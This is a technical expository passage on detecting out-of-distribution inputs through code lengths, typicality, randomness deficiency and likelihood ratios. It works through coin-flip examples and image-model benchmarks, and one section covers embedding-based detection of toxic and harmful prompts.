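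The test needs batches because the code lengths of normal images vary widely and overlap with those of foreign images. They vary widely because neighbouring pixels depend on each other, unlike 3,072 independent coin flips, and because photographs range from empty skies to dense foliage. Averaging over M independent images divides the standard deviation by √M but leaves the gap between the two sources' mean code lengths unchanged. If the means are one standard deviation apart, the gap is 1.4 standard errors for a batch of two and 5 for a batch of 25.

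The table gives the share of foreign batches that the test flagged. Glow and PixelCNN are the image models from the earlier house-number experiments, and NotMNIST is a collection of letters in varied typefaces.

| Model and training images | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
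| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

False alarms on normal batches stayed at 5% or below. Ten house-number (SVHN) images are enough to correct the first view's best-known failure. An ordinary t-test on the code lengths did about as well, flagging 44% of SVHN batches of two, so the gain seems to come from checking for codes that are too short as well as too long, rather than from any special property of the statistic.

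The last row shows a failure that larger batches don't fix. Under PixelCNN, the code lengths of letters and of clothing have almost identical distributions. As M grows, the test statistic approaches the gap between the foreign source's average code length and the entropy, and here that gap is close to zero. The model still contained usable information, because a test that compared how the likelihood responds to small changes in each image flagged every batch of ten.

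Two other cases were just as hard. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs, even when each batch held 150 images. When Glow was trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA, CIFAR photographs had an average code length closer to the estimated entropy than held-out faces did, so no threshold could reject the photographs without also rejecting the faces.

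Some errors come from the model rather than the test, because the typical set of a learned distribution can differ from the true source's. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) proposes training several models and accepting only inputs that are typical under all of them. The intersection of these models' typical sets approximately recovers the true typical set.

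Many applications have to judge inputs one at a time. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) scored single images by how far their likelihood was from the median for normal images. With a PixelCNN-type model trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69, but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.77 for celebrity faces, which tended to have long codes. A detector that flags both short and long codes loses some accuracy when the foreign inputs all have short codes or all have long ones.

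### Prompts in a thin shell

The same geometry also appears in text when a network turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) embedded 10,000 harmless prompts in 1,024 dimensions and measured their distances from the mean. The distances closely followed the distribution expected for a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian, with 90% of the prompts in a thin shell.

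They then compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Euclidean distance from the mean of the safe texts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733. Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by the safe texts' spread, reached 0.944. For a Gaussian fitted to the safe embeddings, code length grows with the square of the Mahalanobis distance, so the two rank texts identically. An AUROC based on distance alone counts only large distances as suspicious, not small ones. The result is evidence that embeddings form a shell, but the first view would also predict the separation.

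Mahalanobis distance did much worse in the main evaluation, where the safe prompts came from several collections. Its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.73 on six sets of toxic or hateful text. On six sets of harmful requests and other adversarial prompts, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 and was below 0.5 on five. As in the house-number example, prompts in those five sets tended to be closer to the centre than safe ones. Also flagging prompts that are unusually close to the centre might catch some of them.

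The detector that Ganguly and colleagues finally propose uses nearest-neighbour statistics instead of a code length. It embeds each prompt with three different networks and computes four statistics from each embedding. One statistic, for example, tests whether the new prompt is as close to some safe reference prompt as that reference prompt's own neighbours are. A model fitted only to safe prompts then scores how unusual the twelve resulting numbers are.

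The better of its two versions for toxicity had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 on the toxic and hateful text and 0.58 to 0.96 on the harmful requests. Two of the four statistics use the new prompt's distance to its neighbours among the other prompts being tested. In a separate comparison, removing these two statistics raised the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. Much of the detector's performance therefore comes from comparing groups, as in the typicality test for images.

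Performance also depends on what the safe examples contain. Every method scored close to 0.5 on a collection of paired chatbot responses where people had preferred one response to the other. The preferred responses themselves contained plenty of profanity, and a pair might differ by a single word.

### Which statistic should be typical?

String C, a hundred tails followed by 900 heads, is the obvious objection to the second view. Its code length is exactly average, but it looks nothing like the output of a coin. We can detect this with another statistic, the number of switches between heads and tails. In 1,000 flips of the 90% coin, there are about 180 switches on average, with a standard deviation of 16. C has only one, which is 11 standard deviations below average.

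Code length can't detect this because it depends only on the number of tails. It is an excellent test for a coin with a different bias, but it can't test the order of the flips. If the model is a fair coin, every string of 1,000 flips has a code of exactly 1,000 bits, so even 1,000 heads counts as typical by this measure.

Wang and colleagues constructed a Gaussian counterpart to C. The first two coordinates form a random point on a circle of radius √2, and every later pair repeats them. The full vector is always at distance √d from the centre, in the middle of the shell, but the repetition is obvious when the coordinates are read in order. Their alternative test predicts each pixel from the earlier ones and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated, which they should not be in normal images. With the same PixelCNN-type model, this test had AUROCs of 0.83 for house numbers and 0.97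 for faces, better than the two-sided likelihood test on both.

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes a test that uses a different statistic, based on the gradient of the log-likelihood, which measures how quickly the log-likelihood changes with the input. The paper reports that this test did better than other methods on several benchmarks. For a standard Gaussian, the gradient's length is the distance from the centre, so the repeating point would still pass.

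Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use many likelihoods instead of one. Their model is built from smaller distributions over subsets of the variables, and they compare a batch's average likelihood under each part with the value the model predicts. On tabular data and handwritten digits, this detected foreign batches better than a typicality test. They point out that the method cannot distinguish two sources with the same averages for all the chosen parts.

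A defender of the second view can accept that code length is only one of many statistics and require an input to be typical on several of them. The statistics must be fixed before the input arrives, since any string fails some test designed around it. Even D fails a test that flags any string equal to D. Adding tests can also raise the total false-alarm rate. With ten statistics and a total limit of 1%, setting each test's false-alarm rate at 0.1% always keeps the total within the limit.

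Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, apply this reply to single images. Their model is a continuous normalizing flow, which gradually transforms Gaussian noise into an image and can run backwards to turn an image into noise. If the model is accurate, running it backwards on a normal image should give 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One image therefore provides a large sample for a statistical test.

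The method first uses the Anderson-Darling statistic to compare the sorted numbers with the bell curve they should follow, which detects a wrong mean, spread or shape. It then splits the numbers into frequencies to detect repeating patterns. For independent noise, the standard deviation of the power across frequencies is about equal to the mean. A repeating pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies, which raises the ratio of standard deviation to mean. The method ranks both results against those from held-out normal images and takes the more extreme one as the image's score. It sets the threshold using a separate held-out set.

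Bomatter and colleagues compared this method with plain likelihood and with the typicality test applied to one image at a time. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training images | Foreign images | Likelihood | Typicality | Two checks on the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
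| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The typicality test scores below 0.5 when the foreign code lengths cluster more tightly around the entropy than the normal ones do. In the coin example, an extreme case is a source that produces a tail on exactly every tenth flip. Its code is 469 bits every time, so it looks more typical than almost any real sample. CIFAR-10 has the opposite problem. Its own images vary so much in complexity that the ones the test ranked as most foreign were mostly simple CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds.

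The two checks largely avoid this bias, but the first sometimes flags normal photographs because large patches of constant background remain visible in the noise. The method had a higher average than typicality over 19 kinds of corruption (0.85 against 0.69), but it was worse at detecting images with added Gaussian noise (0.91 against 1.00) or altered contrast (0.60 against 0.69). Its AUROC for faces was 0.671, which means that many faces turn into noise that looks ordinary on both checks.

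Adding more statistics would catch more such cases, but any fixed list misses some patterns. Suppose a string has a tail wherever the corresponding decimal digit of π is 8, and heads everywhere else. It should have about the right number of tails, the right number of changes and no conspicuous frequencies, yet a short program can print it.

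## Third view: an input is unlikely when another code beats the model's

A program that prints the string built from the digits of π needs perhaps a few hundred bits, and its length hardly grows with the number of flips. The 90% coin's code needs about 469,000 bits to encode a million flips of that string.

The third view relies on gaps of this kind. It treats an input as unlikely to have come from the model if another code for that input is much shorter than the model's. An anomaly is therefore an input that compresses better than its probability under the model would suggest, whereas in the first view it is an input that is hard to compress.

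### Randomness deficiency

The gap between the model's code and the best possible description is the randomness deficiency:

deficiency of x = -log2 P(x) - K(x|P).

K(x|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a computer given a description of P. For a typical draw from P, no program is much shorter than P's codeword for it, so the deficiency is close to zero. In *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025) call an observation anomalous when it is "more compressible than usual" for the process that produced it.

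The 90% coin is simple enough that K(x|P) hardly differs from K(x), so the rough description lengths from the earlier table still apply.

| String | Code length under the model | Shortest description, roughly | Deficiency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all heads | 152 | 10 | 142 | flag |
| B: half and half, random-looking | 1,737 | 1,000 | 737 | flag |
| C: 100 tails, then 900 heads | 469 | 20 | 449 | flag |
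| D: 100 tails, scattered | 469 | 470 | about 0 | pass |

The detector flags A, B and C and passes only D, the one string that looks like the coin's ordinary output. B has no short description, but writing it out flip by flip takes 737 fewer bits than the model's code. C, which passed under both earlier views, has one of the largest deficiencies.

The difference is clearest for a fair coin, because all strings of a given length then have equally long codes under the model. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of n heads in a row. The model's code takes n bits, but a program needs only about log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n bits, or about 17 bits for 1,000 heads.

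Ebtekar and colleagues give a similar example, in which an instrument's readings follow a Gaussian centred on zero and are recorded in steps of a millionth of a standard deviation. A reading of exactly zero is the most probable one, but its codeword takes 21 bits and a trivial program that prints 0 is shorter, so the reading counts as unusual. They would also count it as unusual if a transmission fault made all of a system's sensors show the same idle value.

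Per Martin-Löf introduced the idea in 1966 for fair-coin strings. To keep high scores for non-randomness rare, he required that at most 2^(n-k) of the 2^n strings of length n score above k. He proved that n minus the complexity of the string, given n, meets this requirement, and that no computable test can give any string a score more than a constant number of bits higher. According to *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, Martin-Löf then extended the theory to coins of any bias and Leonid Levin to arbitrary distributions. Péter Gács later extended Levin's programme by removing restrictions on the spaces it covered. *Relations between randomness deficiencies* (2016) compares several versions of the score that use different kinds of complexity.

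### Why a rival code rarely wins by much

No program can compute the deficiency in general, but any particular rival code comes with a guarantee. Suppose an engineer chooses a prefix code with lengths L(x) before seeing the input. Its saving on x is

s(x) = -log2 P(x) - L(x).

If x really comes from P, the average value of 2^s(x) is

Σ P(x) 2^s(x) = Σ P(x) × 2^(-L(x)) / P(x) = Σ 2^(-L(x)) ≤ 1,

where the last step is the Kraft inequality. Markov's inequality then limits how often the saving can be large. If 2^s(x) were at least 2^k with a probability above 2^(-k), those cases alone would push the average above 1. Therefore

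probability that the rival saves k bits or more ≤ 2^(-k).

A rival code saves 7 bits or more over the model's code on at most 1 in 128 draws from P, and 20 bits or more on at most one in a million. This bound holds for any P and any input length, whether or not the parts of the input are independent. It holds only if the engineer chooses the rival code before seeing the input, because anyone who already knows the input can design a code that describes it in one bit.

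A crude rival is enough for the coin strings. Let its first bit state which of two methods follows. One method writes each flip directly in one bit. The other uses 1 bit for the first outcome, 10 bits for the number of runs and 10 bits for the length of each run. The rival uses whichever method is shorter:

- A takes 22 bits, a saving of 130.
- B takes 1,001 bits, a saving of 736.
- C takes 32 bits, a saving of 437.
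- D takes 1,001 bits, which is 532 more than the model's code.

The detector can therefore flag A with a false-alarm bound of 2^(-130) without calculating K. It misses the π string because neither method can exploit that pattern. Adding a π program as another method would catch it, but would slightly lengthen the header on every string. Specifying one of m methods takes log2 m bits, so an engineer can look for a million different patterns if the saving is reduced by about 20 bits. This is the same correction as dividing a false-alarm limit among several tests.

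The rival can also adapt to the input as long as it pays for doing so. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* constructs such a test for a fair coin. The rival code uses the frequency of heads in the string itself, p, and spends log2(n + 1) bits on stating the number of heads. Its saving is

n(1 - h(p)) - log2(n + 1),

where h(p) is the entropy per flip of a coin with bias p. With 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the saving is 29.0 - 10.0 = 19.1 bits, after rounding, so the chance of a saving that large is at most about 1 in 550,000. The actual chance of a split at least as uneven as 600 to 400 is about 1 in 3.7 billion. The bound is safe, but a test designed for one statistic can be much sharper.

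Savings on independent inputs add up. If ten such inputs each save 2 bits, the total is 20 bits and the bound for the batch is about one in a million. Statisticians call a quantity like 2^s(x) an e-value because its average under the hypothesis is at most 1. Ebtekar and colleagues prefer e-values to ordinary p-values partly because e-values make evidence easier to combine.

### One code in place of all tests

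Conversely, any statistical test can be turned into another code. If a test rejects a set of strings with total probability 2^(-k) under P, we can multiply the probability of each rejected string by 2^k and give every other string probability zero. The new probabilities add up to 1, so they define a code that describes every rejected string in k fewer bits than the model's code. For example, a test that rejects strings with too few switches between heads and tails is equivalent to a code that shortens such strings.

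A universal code combines all these rivals. Chater and Vitányi, in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, describe a universal computer as having a code book that lists every computable code. A message begins with the index of one code and continues with the input encoded in that code. For any input, the universal code is therefore longer than any computable rival by at most the length of the rival's index. Randomness deficiency thus detects everything any computable test detects, up to a constant number of bits that depends on the test, so a single comparison can in principle replace the open-ended list of statistics in the second view.

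As with Kolmogorov complexity, the constant hardly matters for a very long input, but it can determine whether a single short input counts as unlikely. For instance, gzip adds 144 bits of header and trailer to every file, which is more than string A's deficiency of 142 bits. And if a programming language had a single-character command that prints D, D would have a deficiency of over 450 bits in that language. A threshold of 7 bits therefore has a definite meaning for a particular compressor, but for Kolmogorov complexity it has one only after the language is fixed.

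Giving the rival code access to P also matters. The *Lecture notes* use K(x) instead of K(x|P), which changes the deficiency by at most the length of a description of P, up to a constant. This change is harmless for a coin, but a large neural network may take billions of bits to describe. Without access to the network, a rival code may be unable to match the network's code even for an input that is clearly strange. Suppose a language model assigns 3,000 bits to a page of English that repeats one unusual sentence over and over. A rival code with access to the model could use it to encode the sentence once and then add the number of repetitions, while a rival code without access would have to encode the sentence from scratch.

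The deficiency has another advantage over raw probability density, which changes when someone rescales the measurements. According to the *Lecture notes*, applying a computable function to x and changing P to match raises the deficiency by at most the description lengths of the function and P, up to a constant. For example, converting a number from binary to decimal cannot make it much more anomalous.

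### Atypicality

Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017) turned the theory into a practical method in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*. They define a sequence as atypical if it takes fewer bits to encode "in itself" than with the best code for typical sequences. They aim to find interesting data in large collections, such as heart recordings, genomes or underwater sound, without knowing beforehand what to look for. They argue that rarity is not enough to make data interesting, since many outliers are junk, and that an interesting outlier has a structure of its own.

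The definition needs both code lengths. A threshold on the typical code length alone fails when the typical data are fair-coin flips, because every string of a given length has the same code length. Comparing compressed sizes alone fails to distinguish a coin that lands heads one time in three from a coin that lands heads two times in three. The coins have the same entropy, so a good compressor shrinks their outputs equally. The difference between the two code lengths does distinguish them, because the code for one coin uses an extra third of a bit per flip, on average, to encode the other's output.

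Høst-Madsen and colleagues insist on counting every bit that a decoder would need, even though nobody intends to transmit anything. If the rival code leaves out its header or its parameters, it becomes far too easy to encode a sequence "in itself". For a coin with known bias p, they test strings of length l against coins of any other bias. A string in which heads have frequency q is atypical if

l × D(q‖p) > τ + (3/2) log2 l.

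D(q‖p) is the number of extra bits per flip that the known coin's code uses on such a string. Stating the frequency q takes half of log2 l bits, and stating where the string ends takes roughly another log2 l. The constant τ includes the bits needed to announce that a string is atypical. If the engineer expects one string in a thousand to be atypical, the announcement takes 10 bits.

The formula makes strings of different lengths comparable, so one can use it to search a long recording for unusual stretches. With a fair coin and τ = 7, a stretch of 50 flips is atypical if it contains at least 41 heads (82%), while a stretch of 10,000 needs only about 53% heads. For a fixed string of 1,000 fair flips, the bound on the probability of a false alarm, 2^(1-τ) / l^(3/2), is about one in two million. Searching many overlapping stretches raises the risk, but Høst-Madsen and colleagues prove that the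 chance of any given flip belonging to an atypical stretch still falls almost as fast as 2^(-τ).

This version of the test would flag A and B but pass C, because it compares the model's code only with codes for coins with a different bias. The definition also allows more flexible universal codes, including ones that learn which symbols tend to follow which, and those would use C's long runs to shorten its description.

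Høst-Madsen and colleagues treat atypicality as a property of the data, whatever its cause. For example, a casino's security staff would want to examine a gambler's extraordinary run of wins whether it came from fraud or luck. Ideally, then, a sequence is either atypical or not, and there are no false alarms. This approach suits a search for things worth a closer look. But an engineer who wants to know whether an input came from a different source still has to count atypical inputs drawn by chance from the model's own distribution as false alarms. The 2^(-k) inequality limits how often these occur.

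Measurements and images need a different kind of competing code, because no universal code covers every continuous distribution. One approach is to compress the input with the model and then try to compress the result again. Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using BiGAN and MDL*, note that the output of an optimal code looks like fair-coin flips, so any further compression is evidence that the input did not come from the model's distribution. For continuous data, they use a network to turn each input into a vector that should follow a Gaussian distribution, then look for a better Gaussian code for a batch of these vectors.

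*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding* (Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a more general method. The method starts from a list of statistics, such as the covariances of the vector's entries or its squared length. Each statistic gets a code based on the maximum entropy distribution, which matches the statistic's observed average and is otherwise as spread out as possible. The code has the same average length for every source that gives the statistic that average, so it works even if the foreign source's distribution has a quite different shape. The detector combines the codes, adds the bits needed to state each code's parameters and its place in the list, and compares the total length with that of the model's code.

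The penalty for parameters has a statistical justification. Abolfazli and colleagues show that the smallest detectable departure from the model grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters in the statistic. Simple statistics detect small departures better but miss complicated ones, so the method includes both simple and complex statistics.

They tested the method with Glow, the image model from the earlier experiments, trained on handwritten digits. Because the method inverts large matrices, they shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 8 by 8. The method and the typicality test both separated batches of clothing or letters from digits perfectly. Results varied more for slightly altered digits. The table shows AUROCs.

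| Change to the digits | Maximum entropy codes, batches of 50 | Typicality, batches of 50 | Maximum entropy codes, batches of 200 | Typicality, batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom factor from 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.000 | 0.502 | 1.000 | 0.510 |
| Zoom factor from 1 to 1.1 | 0.788 | 0.944 | 0.911 | 0.980 |
| Brightness factor from 0.2 to 1 | 0.883 | 0.430 | 0.949 | 0.315 |
| Brightness factor from 0.2 to 2 | 0.978 | 0.788 | 0.980 | 0.911 |

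When images could be zoomed in or out, typicality did no better than guessing, presumably because the two kinds of zoom shift the average code length in opposite directions. The rival codes detected the change every time in this case. They did worse than typicality only when the zoom factor stayed between 1 and 1.1. These results are for batches of at least 50 tiny images, so they don't show how well the method would work on one photograph.

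### Image compressors as rivals

An ordinary image compressor can provide the other code for a single photograph. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, arrived at this idea by investigating why a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gives shorter codes to SVHN house numbers. They compared 12 collections of images and found that the simplest had the highest likelihoods. Single-colour images came first, followed by handwritten characters and clothing on black backgrounds. Random noise came last, below colourful road signs and photographs with busy backgrounds.

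To vary complexity directly, they averaged images of random pixels over blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, then enlarged the results to 32 by 32 pixels by repeating values. Blocks one pixel wide leave the noise unchanged, and a block 32 pixels wide turns the whole image into a single colour. As the blocks grew, the log-likelihood rose at every step under both Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN. None of these images resembles a photograph, so similarity to the training data can hardly explain the increase. However, averaging also reduces the contrast between blocks, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of larger blocks from the effect of lower contrast.

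Serrà and colleagues then measured each image's complexity by its size after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. They used PNG, JPEG2000 and the newer FLIF. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between -0.90 and -0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between -0.75 and -0.78 for models trained on the clothing images of FashionMNIST. These correlations pool all the collections, and extreme cases such as single colours and pure noise strengthen them.

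Compressed size alone was also about as bad as Glow at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.077 compared with Glow's 0.083. The two scores differed more on other collections. For road signs, compressed size had an AUROC of 0.356 and Glow had 0.609, so the model had learned something the compressor couldn't measure.

Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size L(x) from the model's code length:

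S(x) = -log2 p(x) - L(x).

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and a high S suggests a foreign image. Every compressor defines a distribution in which an image that takes L(x) bits in total has probability 2^(-L(x)), so S is also a likelihood ratio between the compressor and the trained model. It has the same form as the saving in atypicality, although Serrà and colleagues leave out the compressor's file headers. An image of a house number has a short code under both the model and the compressor, so the subtraction removes much of its misleading advantage.

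The table shows AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor. "Likelihood" means using the model's code length alone.

| Images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Other photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
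| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Other photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Road signs (TrafficSign) | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Random pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

S corrects the reversal for simple images and still detects noise. It also did better than a two-sided test on the code lengths of single images. With Glow, the two-sided test reached 0.845 for house numbers and 0.458 for faces, while S reached 0.950 and 0.863.

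The weak results are for photographs that resemble the training set. With PixelCNN++, S barely improved detection of CIFAR-100 and made detection of TinyImageNet worse. Serrà and colleagues point out that both collections share some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so not all of their images are really unfamiliar. A general-purpose compressor also has no advantage on these photographs, because although it can encode a plain background in fewer bits than a photograph model, it can't do the same for an unfamiliar animal.

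The choice of compressor can matter as much as the choice of model. For house numbers under Glow, the AUROC was 0.787 with PNG, 0.950 with FLIF and 0.974 with JPEG2000. For a Glow model trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF but 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing. Larger models usually gave better results. For house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.765 with the smallest Glow to 0.950 with the largest.

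None of these AUROCs requires the compressor to beat the model. If every photograph had an S of -1.0 and every house number an S of -0.3, S would separate them perfectly even though the model's code was shorter for every image. The 2^(-k) inequality gives a useful bound only when S is above zero, but the bound then tightens quickly. A saving of just 0.01 bits per dimension is 30.7 bits for an image with 3,072 dimensions, which puts the bound below one in a billion. The experiment therefore supports using S to rank images, but it does not directly test the inequality.

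### Rivals that start from the training data

A compressor such as FLIF does not learn from the training images. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead compared the main model with a background model trained on damaged copies of those images. They suspected that background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a digit, dominate the likelihood. To make the copies, they replaced randomly chosen pixels with random values, which destroys much of an object's shape but leaves many features of the background. The score is the main model's code length minus the background model's. If both models encode the background equally well, its bits cancel, and the score depends on the object.

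Serrà and colleagues compared the background-model method with S, using Glow and FLIF for S. The background-model method had an AUROC of 0.997 for distinguishing handwritten digits from clothing and 0.912 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, while S reached 0.998 and 0.950. They object that the background model needs extra training and two settings that someone has to choose, and that the cancellation works only if both models have learned the background equally well. The method's advantage is that the engineer can design the background model to target a known source of misleading bits.

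Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, get the competing code by adjusting the model's encoding to each input. They use a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network converts an image into a distribution over a few hidden variables and a decoder network converts those variables back into an image. For each new image, they keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder's output to fit that image as well as possible. The likelihood regret is the resulting improvement in the model's estimate of the log-likelihood. It should be small for an image like the training data, because training has already fitted the encoder to such images, and larger for an image unlike them.

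Suppose the rival code uses the coin that best fits each string. For A, that coin always lands heads, so the code length falls from 152 bits to 0. For B, it is a fair coin, which saves 737 bits. For C and D, it is the 90% coin itself, which saves nothing. Refitting therefore detects A and B but again misses C, because it can reveal only differences that the model's adjustable parts can express.

Refitting also breaks the 2^(-k) inequality, because the engineer now chooses the rival after seeing the string. The best-fitting coin is never worse than the original, so it appears to save something on almost every string. The probabilities that strings of 1,000 flips receive, each from its own best-fitting coin, add up to about 40 instead of 1. Subtracting log2 40, or 5.3 bits, from every saving restores the inequality.

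Large neural networks have no such simple correction. A network free to change all its parameters could memorise the new image, which would make the saving large for both normal and foreign images. Keeping the decoder fixed limits this, but experiments on normal images are still needed to determine how large a regret must be to count as suspicious.

### When the model fits its own data poorly

The inequality limits false alarms on inputs drawn from P, the distribution that the model has learned. Real normal inputs come from a different distribution Q, which the model only approximates. On average, a rival code built from Q would save all the extra bits that P's code uses on normal inputs, so a good enough rival can beat the model on those inputs.

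Suppose a coin lands heads 88% of the time but the model gives heads a probability of 90%. The model's code wastes only 0.003 bits per flip, or 3 bits over 1,000 flips, and the error is unlikely to matter. Over 100,000 flips it wastes 303 bits. Another code that adapts to the frequency of heads, and uses about 9 bits to state it, would be more than 290 bits shorter than the model's on a typical normal string. The detector would flag that string and attach a false-alarm bound of 2^(-290), although the real false-alarm rate would be close to 100%.

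Image models are large enough for the same thing to happen. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained used 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs, while the larger original Glow used 3.35, a difference of about 338 bits per image. A detector that used the larger model as the rival would therefore flag an average new photograph as something the smaller model generates with a probability below 2^(-338). This would be correct about the smaller model, even though the photograph is normal.

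The last row of the table for S contains a milder example. Serrà and colleagues compared each collection with Glow's CIFAR-10 training images, and even new CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of 0.618, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect whether an image was in Glow's training set. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC was only 0.514 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.535 for CIFAR-100.

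Serrà and colleagues suggest several ways to set a threshold, including flagging every image with S above zero and taking a quantile of S over the training set. Taking the quantile over held-out images instead, as under the first view, controls the false-alarm rate even if the model fits poorly, but the number of held-out images then limits how strong the evidence can be. With 999 of them, the smallest possible tail probability is one in a thousand, however many bits the rival code saves.

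## Fourth view: a model of normal data cannot decide alone

Under the third view, a detector compares the model's code with another code that an engineer has picked, such as an image format or a model of damaged photographs. The fourth view is that the detector's decision depends heavily on this second code. A model of normal data gives the probability of an input if it is normal. How likely the input is to be normal also depends on how probable it would be if it came from somewhere else, and the model contains no information about that.

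### Bayes' rule in bits

Suppose that a fraction α of all inputs come from a foreign source with distribution Q, and the rest come from the normal source P. By Bayes' rule,

odds that x is foreign = α / (1 - α) × Q(x) / P(x).

The input affects the odds only through the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x). The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the code length of x under P minus its code length under Q. A perfect model of normal data gives only the code length under P, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this number alone does not determine the ratio.

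At any given rate of false alarms, no other score catches a larger share of the foreign inputs than the ratio, so the ratio also has the highest AUROC. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result that Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) restate in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*.

The verdict on each of the four coin strings changes with Q. Consider four foreign sources:

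- a coin that lands heads 99% of the time
- a fair coin
- a switch that gives only tails up to some point and only heads afterwards, with all 1,001 switching points equally likely
- a recorder that replays one of 1,000 earlier outputs of the normal coin, including D but not A, B or C

The table gives the evidence, in bits, for each source against the 90% coin. A negative number favours the 90% coin, and "impossible" means the foreign source cannot produce the string.

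| String | 99% coin | Fair coin | Switch | Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all heads | 138 | -848 | 142 | impossible |
| B: half and half, random-looking | -1,592 | 737 | impossible | impossible |
| C: 100 tails, then 900 heads | -208 | -531 | 459 | impossible |
| D: 100 tails, scattered | -208 | -531 | impossible | 459 |

Every string is overwhelming evidence for a foreign source in one column and against one in another. Even D, which passes under all three earlier views, almost certainly came from the recorder if a recorder might be connected. The base rate matters less because the evidence is so strong. If one string in a thousand is foreign, 10 bits of evidence make the odds even.

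Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, distinguish outliers from out-of-distribution inputs, which the earlier views tend to merge. An outlier is unusual for its own source, and they consider low density a reasonable sign of one. An out-of-distribution input comes from another source and need not be an outlier. In their example, normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the foreign data follow a narrower Gaussian with the same mean. If the narrower Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1, foreign points have codes 0.71 bits shorter on average than normal points, and a detector that flags long codes has an AUROC of only 0.06.

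The first view's tail probability still controls false alarms, but normal data cannot tell an engineer how many foreign inputs the detector will catch.

### A blind spot for every score

The typicality test and the extra statistics of the second view were attempts to catch what code length misses. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no such attempt can succeed against every foreign source. For essentially any score computed from a single input, some foreign source makes the detector no better than guessing, even if P is known perfectly.

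For code length, one such source draws the number of tails exactly as the 90% coin would, then puts all the tails at the front. Its code lengths have the same distribution as the coin's, so any threshold flags the same share of strings from both, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This source produces string C when it draws 100 tails.

The same recipe works for other scores. We group all possible strings by score, choose each group as often as the normal coin would, and always emit the same string from that group. Counting switches between heads and tails would expose the source that puts its tails first, but combining both statistics into one score only makes the groups smaller, so the recipe can still work. It gives a source that differs from the coin but has the same distribution of scores, as long as some group with nonzero probability under the coin contains more than one string.

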